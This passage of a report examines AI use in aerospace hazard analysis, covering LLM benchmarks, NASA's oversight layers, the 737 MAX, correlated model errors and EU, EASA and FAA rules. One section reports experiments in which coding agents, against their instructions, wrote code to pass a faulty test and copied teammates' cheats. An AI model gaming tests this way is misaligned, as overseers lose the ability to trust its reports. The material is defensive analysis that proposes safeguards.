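| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.50 |

A literal request might name connector J14, while a relational paraphrase might mention the pin on the wire that feeds the cooling unit. The exact-text rule was perfect on literal requests, because the researchers had put identifying text in them, but useless on relational paraphrases. The LLMs did better on relational paraphrases, but still poorly. The exact-text rule scored 0.76 on paraphrases that described a part's function in different words, better than all three models.

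The LLMs did especially poorly on long lists. On 48 harder requests, which included the paraphrases, they scored between 0.90 and 1.00 with four changes to choose from, and between 0.14 and 0.40 with 64. The exact-text rule scored 0.67 on the long lists. Splitting a large revision into smaller lists might help, but the split must not drop the change the engineer meant.

### The price of abstaining

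The models often answered requests they should have declined. Qwen abstained correctly in 10 of the 24 cases, and the other two models never did. Shoaib and colleagues then tried a stricter policy, which made a model abstain if none of its selections had unique supporting text in the request.

| Model | Reports issued when it should have abstained (of 24) | Reports issued for answerable requests (of 144) | Fully correct reports lost |
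|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10, reduced to 4 | 120, reduced to 97 | 6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 20, reduced to 4 | 143, reduced to 107 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 20, reduced to 4 | 125, reduced to 86 | 6 |

The share of answerable requests that received a report fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, but most of the lost reports contained errors. Of the 36 reports Llama lost, for example, only 8 were fully correct. An engineer would have to handle all 36 requests by hand, but that is probably better than receiving 28 flawed reports that look finished.

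The policy didn't solve the problem of requests with conflicting instructions. All three models still issued reports for four of the six, because those four included text that matched a real change. The researchers also designed the policy after seeing the main results, so it needs a test on new cases.

They warn against recording an abstention as a report with no affected parts. A reader would conclude that someone had traced the change and found no effects, when nobody had established which change to trace.

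The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The designs and requests were synthetic, and no independent experts assessed how realistic they were. The strongest models available in late 2026 would probably do much better, especially on the paraphrases and long lists, so the scores are a poor guide to how those models would perform for a company. But a company can run small models on its own computers, which keeps its designs private and lets it store the exact model for as long as it needs to.

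### A complete trace from the wrong starting point

Suppose the engineer asks about the cooling system's pin and the model selects the change in wire thickness instead. The fixed rules then find the connectors at each end of that wire, the requirement it serves and the test that covers it. Every link is correct and the report looks complete, so the engineer repeats the wire's test and nobody tests the cooling system's new pin.

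For the benchmark, Shoaib and colleagues measured how much these mistakes matter by running the fixed rules on the models' selections for the 48 harder requests. They used designs with about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items. Given the correct selections, the rules found exactly the right affected parts, as they were designed to. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.73 when the rules used the models' selections. The size of the design made little difference, so most of the error came from the selection step.

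A reviewer should therefore compare the selected changes with the original request before reading the list of effects. This takes little time, since a request usually covers only a few changes, while the list of effects may include hundreds of parts. The program has to save the request and the full list of changes, including those the model didn't select, so that the reviewer can tell what was left out.

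### Links and citations written by AI

Engineers may also ask an AI to write the traceability links, because keeping a traceability matrix up to date is tedious. An AI can do this well, as GPT-4o did when Raeisdanaei and colleagues had it link hazards with losses. But these links are also AI output, so someone has to check them.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which concerns AI-produced research, points out that a passing check certifies the artifact checked, not its author's claim about it. In a traceability matrix, software can easily confirm that a requirement is linked to a test and that the test passed, but it generally can't confirm that the test covers the requirement. If an AI links "close the valve above 4 bar" to a test that only confirms that the pressure sensor switches on, the matrix will have no empty cells even though no test covers the valve.

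Citations have the same weakness. Immordino and colleagues built a second assistant that answers questions about European drone rules, using and citing only passages retrieved from the official text. When a question used the same wording as the rules, the search always ranked the right passage first. Yet only half of the answers to those questions were fully supported by the retrieved text and the citations, and only half used the right passage.

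The test was very small. The paper describes 15 questions, but its percentages fit a total of 12, and its categories don't account for all the answers. The result is a useful warning but not a reliable error rate. The links from HaGen's hazard scenarios to past incident reports should be read with similar caution.

The only thorough check is for an engineer to read both ends of a link, such as the requirement and the test procedure. A program with thousands of links could do this for every link to a safety-critical requirement and for a random sample of the rest.

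### What happened and why

A provenance record can show that the description of the rocket stage left out the vent line, that the model returned forty rows, and that a particular engineer accepted them, but not why the model wrote those rows. The Aerospace Industries Association says that for some modern AI systems an explanation may be impossible.

An engineer can ask the model for its reasons, and it will usually give a plausible answer. *LOGIC* required each model to provide a rationale with its selection. But a rationale is also generated text and may not describe the process that produced the selection. Immordino and colleagues save their model's reasoning trace, the working text it writes before its answer, because it helps experts find faults. They store it separately and never use it as evidence for a claim about the rules. A program could adopt the same practice and label any explanation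 from a model as output.

The engineer's reason for accepting the table is different, because she is accountable for it and colleagues can question her about it. She should record her reason when she signs, since after an accident she might sincerely remember a better one than she had.

Investigators can learn more about the model's behavior by rerunning it, for example 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with the vent line added to the description. If ice appeared in none of the first 20 tables and 18 of the second 20, the missing information would be a very likely cause of the gap. If ice rarely appeared in either set, adding the vent line to future descriptions would not be enough to fix the problem. The experiment needs both the saved input and the original model, since a newer model might list ice with or without the vent line.

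## Program reviews, independent authority and the limits of layered checks

Good records help investigators after an accident, but someone still has to find the missing hazard before launch. NASA projects have several layers of oversight that could catch it, and an error has to get past all of them to reach the rocket. These layers give less protection if they can all fail for the same reason.

### Oversight of a NASA project

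Most of the rules are in NPR 7120.5F, the directive on managing space flight projects, which NASA (2024) reissued as an interim directive. The printed expiry dates are December 2025 for the interim text and August 2026 for the original (NASA, 2021), so project managers should check which text is in force. The directive binds contractors only as far as their contracts require.

Suppose NASA itself is developing the invented rocket stage. These layers could affect the AI-drafted hazard table:

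| Layer | Who decides | Evidence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible engineer | The engineer, within the assigned task | Drawings, analyses and the AI's full output | Can refuse to sign and can raise the issue, but cannot overrule the project manager |
| Peer review | Colleagues recommend changes and the project responds | The document, plus any sources they ask for | None |
| Life-cycle review | A senior official, after hearing from a review board | Documents and briefings, mostly from the project | Can keep the project from entering its next phase |
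| Technical authority | Engineering, safety or medical officials outside the project's chain of command | Daily contact with the project and the formal case for accepting a risk | Can withhold agreement that the project needs |
| Independent verification and validation (IV&V) | Outside analysts issue findings and the project responds | Software requirements, design, code and tests | None directly, but analysts can take findings to higher officials |
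| Formal dissent | Successively higher managers | A memo with the agreed facts and both positions | Any of those managers can reverse the decision |

Peer reviewers are close enough to the work to ask for the drawings, so they may be the most likely to notice the vent line.

The project manager and an independent Standing Review Board conduct the main life-cycle reviews, such as the preliminary and critical design reviews. They assess the project against six criteria, including its technical approach and how it manages risk. The board's chair and the project manager then brief senior management. At the end of each phase, an official called the Decision Authority decides whether the project may continue. For the highest-priority projects, that official is NASA's associate administrator.

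Board members must follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, but the project manager prepares the documents for the review, so even an independent board may not have independent evidence. Members can ask for more information, but they would need a reason to ask about a vent line that no document mentions.

Technical authority, which NASA (2013) traces to the Columbia board's findings, gives certain officials a separate line of command. Their funding comes from outside the project, and managers at their own center sign their performance appraisals. They sit on the boards that approve changes, so one of them would probably see the hazard table before it entered the baseline. A project can accept remaining safety risk only with their formal agreement. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent.

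Technical authority has limits, though. The project manager must agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority. If the two later disagree, the manager may "proceed at risk" while higher officials resolve the dispute, as long as the next level of management knows. Engineers could therefore keep building a design that the technical authority opposes, and the design would become more expensive to change.

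Independent verification and validation (IV&V) gives a project a second technical team with its own budget, managers and choice of methods. NASA's software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2D, listed as running to March 2027, requires IV&V for the highest-priority projects and certain others, and the project manager must respond to the analysts' findings. Because IV&V is for software, the analysts would examine the code that closes the stage's supply valve but might have no reason to consider ice in a vent line.

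Any team member who can't support a decision can formally dissent. The disagreement goes at least two levels above the original decision, and the dissenter can appeal up to NASA's administrator. The response becomes part of the project's record. This process protects an engineer who knows about a danger, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody has noticed.

The debate over the Artemis II heat shield was about a known problem, because the shield was nearly identical to one that had come back damaged from an uncrewed flight in 2022. *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* (Wattles, 2026) describes how NASA investigated the damage, appointed an independent review team, and decided to fly with a changed re-entry path. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, called the shield "deviant" but thought NASA understood the problem. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut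 and heat shield expert, called the plan "crazy" and had tried for months to get the agency's leaders to listen. The formal process is for team members, so Camarda could not use it to appeal.

That risk got a lot of attention in NASA's layered checks because people had seen the damage. The checks may be much less effective at catching the row missing from the hazard table, because the review board and the technical authorities would assess only the risks on the list.

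### NASA's AI Strategy Board

NASA also has an AI Strategy Board, whose charter took effect in January 2025 (NASA, 2025). Under the charter, the board approves the agency's AI strategy and its annual reporting of AI uses. It also reviews policies, risk criteria and assessments of uses that could affect safety or people's rights. The deputy administrator chairs the board and is the only person who can make its decisions. The other members, including headquarters technical authorities, are advisers.

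The board meets quarterly or as needed. If it met four times a year, it would have to consider about 106 AI uses at each meeting to cover all 425 that NASA has reported. Even then, it would be considering uses rather than individual decisions, and a single use may cover thousands of documents.

The charter allows the chair to bring in additional officials and issue actions, so the board could examine a particular engineering decision. But it does not require projects to send such decisions to the board or give the board a role in approving designs. In practice, the board probably sees policies, inventories and selected assessments.

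Company inventories have the same limitation. The catalog that the Aerospace Industries Association recommends includes the business case, expected benefits, model selection and lessons learned, but its suggested fields do not include who accepted a particular output or what they checked. A manager could learn from it that engineers use an LLM for hazard analysis, but not whether anyone checked the analysis for ice hazards.

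A central board could still require every project to name a person who accepts AI-drafted hazard analyses, and it could warn all projects about a faulty model. Each project's own technical authorities would have to make sure that person checked the analyses adequately. The newer governance board that NASA's deputy administrator announced in September 2026 may change who sets these rules, but projects would still need someone close to the work.

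### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved conventional flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

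The aircraft should have had several protections against this: a safety assessment, a design that tolerated a failed sensor, review by the FAA, and trained pilots. Official investigations found that they were closely connected:

1. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract an unwanted MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor could set off. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) describes an earlier simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.
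2. Because of this assumption, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that the same assumption had made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor. The aircraft had two.
3. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.
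4. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel that the FAA convened, concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

The assumption about pilots therefore affected both their role as the last safeguard and the design decisions that left them to deal with a failed sensor. It also made MCAS seem to need less scrutiny. Another reviewer who accepted the same assumption would probably not have helped much. Comparing the two sensors would have been a more independent check, and Boeing's redesigned MCAS does this.

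The shared assumption doesn't fully explain the crashes. The House committee also blamed production pressure and Boeing's failure to share information, and Indonesian investigators found maintenance errors. But a similar assumption could easily enter an AI-drafted hazard analysis. If an LLM rates a failure as "major" because the crew will respond in time, engineers may plan fewer tests and reviewers may spend less time on that failure. Someone should check the assumption about the crew before anyone relies on the rating.

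### Delegated certification since 2020

Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA allows a company's employees to do some certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every detail of every design, and the company's engineers often know the design best, but they also depend on the company for their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee cited, 39% of respondents who did this work perceived potential undue pressure.

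Congress kept the system but tightened it with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law:

- bars the FAA from delegating certain findings about critical systems until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behavior;
- requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS;
- requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at the largest manufacturers;
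- prohibits companies from interfering with those employees' work.

The ban on early delegation most directly addresses the MCAS failure, because it requires the FAA to check an assumption that several other safeguards may depend on. It wouldn't catch a false assumption that FAA staff also found plausible.

The law also ordered an expert panel to review the system. The Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2024) records a hearing on that review. The panel found that Boeing's reorganization had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against employees doing FAA work.

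The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and renewed the company's authorization for three years from June 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with the agency. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The problem with MCAS was the safety of the design itself, which the certificates do not cover.

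AI could make delegated review less independent even without pressure from managers. If a design engineer and a colleague acting for the FAA both use the company's LLM and document library, they may both miss a hazard missing from the library.

### How shared causes defeat layered checks

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss an error is:

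$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses are common-cause failures that affect all three. The shared cause accounts for 1% of all errors, and the other misses, 9% for each check, remain independent. With *p* as each check's miss rate and *β* as the share of misses with the common cause, the total is approximately:

$$\beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^3 = 0.01 + 0.09^3 = 0.0107 \approx 1.1\%$$

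Out of 1,000 errors, about 11 would get through instead of 1. More checks of the same kind would make little difference:

| Number of checks | Errors missed if independent | Errors missed if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding more checks cannot bring the last column below 1%, because every check misses the errors with the shared cause. Halving the shared portion would reduce the total for three checks to about 0.6%, a much bigger improvement than adding a fourth check would bring.

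Checks can also fail together because some errors are simply harder to find. Suppose each check misses 5% of easy errors and 55% of hard ones, and one error in ten is hard. Each check still misses 10% overall, but all three miss:

$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.55^3 = 0.0168 \approx 1.7\%$$

That is 17 times the figure for independent checks, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Hazards missing from a description are probably hard errors. When every reviewer works from a description that leaves out the vent line, the chance that they all miss the ice may be close to 100%. Multiplying the reviewers' average miss rates would not reveal this.

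### AI models that make the same mistakes

One way to add a layer is to have a second AI check the first, which seems inexpensive. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. They used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions.

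When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger set, compared with about 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the smaller set, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages describe only the questions that both models get wrong, so they can't replace *β* in the formula. But they do matter when one model grades another. Suppose a drafting model makes 100 errors, and the reviewing model would also get 50 of those questions wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50 questions, the reviewer will approve 30 of the errors. If they each chose at random from three wrong answers, it would approve about 17. Kim and colleagues found this effect when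 they used models as judges, and the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weaker models in the vote may explain some of that gap. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

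For a hazard search, a program should therefore have engineers investigate every plausible hazard that any model lists, even if the other models left it out. A vote among the models could discard the only row about ice. Engineers would, however, have more false rows to check.

Managers may also ask several models to forecast a schedule or the chance of a failure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, although that comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size and correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts changes the typical size of the random error by this factor:

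$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging estimates from three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the error by only 8%, compared with 32% for three people with a correlation of 0.2. A manager who gets similar launch dates from three models therefore has less confirmation than it appears.

Most of the models in these studies are older than those available in late 2026. Newer models make fewer errors, but the results from Kim and colleagues suggest the remaining errors may be more alike.

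### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also influence one another when they share a record of their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test.

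| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| No earlier work, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is excellent by the usual measure. However, rejecting a bad artifact does not stop other agents from copying it, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated afterward.

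Something similar might happen with hazard reports. Suppose several agents share a database that accepts a hazard as closed if its entry cites a passed test. One agent cites an irrelevant test for the relief valve, and the database accepts it. Agents working on other hazards see that this works and do the same. The acceptance rule would then have let one bad closure lead to many, and a reviewer reassured by the consistent format might not notice.

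The experiments suggest several precautions. With one cheater present and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after a second warning. An honest agent's note in the work record had almost no effect. Starting a fresh agent with only the previous agent's notes also removed most of the tendency to cheat on a new problem. A program could start a fresh agent this way between hazards, and keep rejected work out of the shared record.

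The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A program should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, in conditions where the model can see other agents' work.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often this happens in engineering work. But they do show that testing an agent alone can give a misleading estimate of how it behaves in a team.

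### Making checks more independent

A program can make its checks more independent by looking for what they share:

| Shared by the checks | Example | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone uses the description without the vent line | Give one reviewer the drawings and access to the hardware |
| Method | Two LLMs read the same text | Use a calculation, a physical test or a conventional program for one check |
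| Earlier results | A reviewer sees that an AI has marked the hazard closed | Hide the result until the reviewer has reached a conclusion |
| Incentives | Both reviewers work for the manager whose schedule is slipping | Include a technical authority from outside the project |

Of the ways reviewers can differ, having different information probably helps most in a hazard search. A skilled reviewer with a different employer, model and method can still miss an ice hazard if nobody tells them about the vent line.

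Bloomfield and Rushby, cited by Tan, propose adding a well-tested guard or a second component of a different kind when engineers can't fully trust an AI component. For the hazard table, a guard could be a short conventional program that compares the table with the stage's parts list and flags every pressurized part without a row. It would flag the vent line without needing any information about ice. An engineer would still have to work out what could go wrong, and the parts list must come from the design database, not from the description the AI received.

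Programs can also measure how often two checks miss the same errors. An engineer could plant 100 errors in copies of old hazard tables and run each check on them separately. If each check misses 10 errors and the checks are independent, about 1 error should get past both. If 6 get past both, the second check catches only 4 of the 10 errors that the first missed. This result is more useful than knowing that each check catches 90% of errors. However, people can plant only errors they have thought of, so the test may underestimate the overlap on unfamiliar hazards.

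### The costs of more layers

Every extra layer of review takes time from people who could be looking for hazards, and a late review leaves less time to fix any problems found. NASA's directive has the project manager, the review board's chair and a center representative assess a project's readiness 30 to 90 days before a major review. This avoids wasting the board's time on an unfinished design, but a hazard table frozen for the review may be out of date when the board meets.

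Adding a reviewer can also make a program less safe if it makes each reviewer less careful. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors instead of 10% because they expect the others to catch them. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a cause they all share, together they miss about 2.6% of errors. Under the same assumption, two careful reviewers who each miss 10% would together miss only about 1.8%.

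*Educating Managers to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Osadchyi, Shantyr and colleagues, 2026) describes diffused accountability as a recurring failure in organizations that use AI. After an error, blame spreads among the software, the data, its developers and its users. The paper is mainly conceptual, with a small survey of students, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Giving each reviewer a different question is still a sensible precaution. One could be responsible for checking whether the valve is large enough, and another for checking whether any pressurized part is missing from the table.

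The same approach reduces box-ticking. The Indonesian investigators noted that MCAS's reliance on one sensor had met the certification requirements, so a reviewer could have checked every box correctly. Asking the reviewer to describe what happens when that sensor fails would have been more useful than asking whether the design complied. A program can't ask such detailed questions about every bracket, so it should reserve them for failures that could kill someone.

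### Staffing and oversight at NASA

Independent checks need experts who have not already worked on the design, and NASA has fewer people to choose from. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts. The panel's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025) focused on leadership, risk management and safety culture. According to NASA, the panel's next report, in February 2026, listed workforce, acquisition, technical authority and budgets among the connected causes of the agency's biggest challenges.

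SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's concern that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, while service contracts blurred responsibility for safety. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) says the panel wanted stronger oversight as NASA moves from its own spacecraft to commercial ones. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, agreed that oversight needed to improve and said the agency was converting contractor jobs into civil service positions to restore its expertise.

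The 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner shows how a contract can limit oversight. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and NASA later brought the two astronauts home on a SpaceX spacecraft. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), an investigation found that NASA's hands-off contract had limited what the agency knew about Starliner's development, and that the program's culture had put the provider's success ahead of technical rigor. Even a technical authority that is independent of the manufacturer can't check the manufacturer's work without the right to see it. If NASA buys a launch service from the company with the invented rocket stage, the contract should give NASA's engineers access to the system description, the AI's input and the drawings.

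Reviewers also have much to examine. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* reports that the panel wanted to make sure schedule pressure did not override prudent risk reduction in the Moon program. In October the panel was preparing to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for the Artemis IV landing, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). The NASA inspector general's *2026 Report on NASA’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) lists establishing a human presence on the Moon as one of five challenges.

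In July 2026, NASA had 46 open recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NASA had resolved none of the four that the GAO considered priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026). The main concerns were costs, cybersecurity and contracting, so the count is weak evidence about engineering reviews. It does show that outside auditors can identify a problem without being able to make the agency fix it.

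Cartier (2026) reports in *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* that staff losses and the rapid consolidation of facilities have made NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center less able to guide future missions safely. Cartier does not attribute any of this to AI. But a center that has lost its only independent expert on cryogenic tanks may be tempted to have an AI do the second review of a hazard table. If an AI also wrote the table, the review would be done on time but might lose much of the independence that makes a second review useful.

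## Rules for AI use in aviation and space agencies

A company that uses an LLM to draft a hazard analysis has few AI-specific rules to follow. Most new aviation rules on AI cover AI that becomes part of an aircraft or an air traffic system, and the US government's main AI rules cover its use by public agencies. Neither covers much of a manufacturer's engineering work, although the company still has to show that its product is safe.

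### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. They cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law, but its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. Article 108 therefore places no direct obligations on manufacturers.

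The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. Article 108 has applied since July 27, 2026. The high-risk requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as some biometric systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Aircraft manufacturers' duties will come from aviation rules with a separate timetable, so August 2028 is not their deadline. The new law also extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, as a "technical correction".

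A safety component is a component of a product or of an AI system that either has a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. An LLM on an engineer's computer is not a component of an airliner, even though its mistakes can end up in one. A hazard analysis tool would also have to be a component of something to qualify, even if its purpose of preventing harm counts as a safety function.

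The Act does place one duty on that engineer's employer. Article 4 requires organizations that supply or use AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account people's training and the context in which they will use the AI. The July amendment weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to ensure sufficient literacy. Training is worthwhile but provides limited protection, as the trial with doctors trained in AI in Pakistan showed.

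### EASA's proposal and its four levels of AI

EASA is turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules in two stages, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second proposal is meant to apply those specifications to individual areas of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not responded to the comments or published the second proposal.

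EASA sorts AI into four levels by how the system and its human user share the work:

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyzes information, with no direct interaction with the user and no link to decisions.
- Level 1: AI helps a person gather information, analyze it or make a decision.
- Level 2: AI and a person work together, and the AI makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically under human oversight.
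- Level 3: AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, which are systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Level 3 appears in the proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI. EASA (2026) released the proposed issue in June and took comments until August 12. Issue 03 also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts. The concept paper is technical guidance, not a regulation, but EASA can base special conditions for an individual project on its objectives.

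By these descriptions, an LLM that drafts a hazard table resembles Level 1, and an agent that closes hazards under supervision resembles Level 2. But the levels describe how much the AI does, not how serious an error would be or whether a reviewer could see it. A Level 1 system that leaves out a fatal hazard can do more harm than a Level 2 system that misfiles a maintenance report.

### Assurance, human oversight and records

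NPA 2025-07 builds on the earlier concept papers. According to EASA's slides on the proposal, the agency keeps several of the papers' objectives and moves over-reliance on AI into the material on human factors. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain the objectives from the point of view of aircraft and equipment manufacturers.

The central idea is *learning assurance*, which means planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in how a model learned from data. A company applying for approval must define what good data means for its system and check the training, validation and test data against that definition. It then measures the model's performance on independent data that reflect real operating conditions, and sets numerical limits on how well the results should carry over to new inputs.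 The aim is to have as much confidence in the model as in conventional software.

These methods are needed because some older ones don't work on neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% code coverage. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the tests were thorough.

EASA expects people to have a clear and workable role in overseeing AI systems. This includes training, responsibility, alerts, and the ability to override the system and recover from its errors. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. The concept papers distinguish between explanations for the engineers and auditors who examine a system and explanations for the pilots or controllers who use it. They call for additional safety measures where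 nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic.

There are two main kinds of records. Developers document the path from raw data to the finished model, so that engineers can trace each version to its data and training run. The system also records data while it operates, to help people monitor its safety and investigate accidents.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models that have been trained on examples with known answers before they are used. It will not accept any models in components at levels A or B, the two most critical.

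These objectives would not work well for an office LLM without changes, because they are about how a model was built, and a manufacturer that rents one can't document that. A useful rule for engineering tools would have to focus more on how people use the output.

EASA's position on tools does this to some extent, since under it a company should qualify any tool whose output nobody fully and independently verifies. It is not yet a rule for AI in general. The second proposal could include one, because EASA's rulemaking plan lists organizations that design and produce aircraft among those affected. EASA is also aware of such tools, as the finalists in a competition at its September conference included Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements.

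### The ED-324/ARP6983 standard

An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also nearly finished. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards body, have worked on it since 2019 under the number ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of December 31.

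SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. The standard covers machine learning built into aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that are trained on examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to level C, where the worst result of a failure is "major". It excludes human factors and information security, and separate reports on both are due at the end of 2026.

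The standard is not a law, and companies would normally use it because a regulator accepts it as a way to show compliance. It covers models inside the product, so it won't help a company decide whether to trust requirements or a hazard analysis written by an LLM. DO-330 remains the more relevant document for software tools.

The standard still depends on engineering work that an AI might do. A company can use the standard only after a safety assessment has rated the system at level C or below. If an LLM drafts that assessment and rates a catastrophic failure as "major", the company could apply the standard to a system too dangerous for it. Boeing's rating of MCAS shows that this kind of mistake can happen even without AI.

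### The FAA's plans

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "standards first" and the FAA's "applications first". The FAA's *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, covers both making AI safe and using AI to improve safety. Under it, the FAA keeps to existing certification methods unless they are clearly insufficient, starts with less critical uses, and relies on industry standards such as ED-324/ARP6983 where it can. Initial approvals are for models that stop learning before they enter service.

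The FAA handles new questions through issue papers, in which it and a company agree on how to show that a particular design complies. Collins Aerospace used this process for a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Pilots can ignore the recommendation, so the function was at level D and a good choice for a trial. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved a method of compliance based on this evidence.

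This approach lets the FAA learn from a real product before writing general rules, but an issue paper for one company's altitude function gives other manufacturers limited guidance. The paper also concerns AI in the aircraft rather than AI used in engineering work. For engineering work, the roadmap's most relevant principle is that designers and developers are accountable, so a manufacturer can't blame an LLM for a design error.

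### High-impact AI in US agencies

US federal agencies must follow Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, including AI that others use on their behalf. It excludes national security systems and most research, and it doesn't regulate private companies' own AI.

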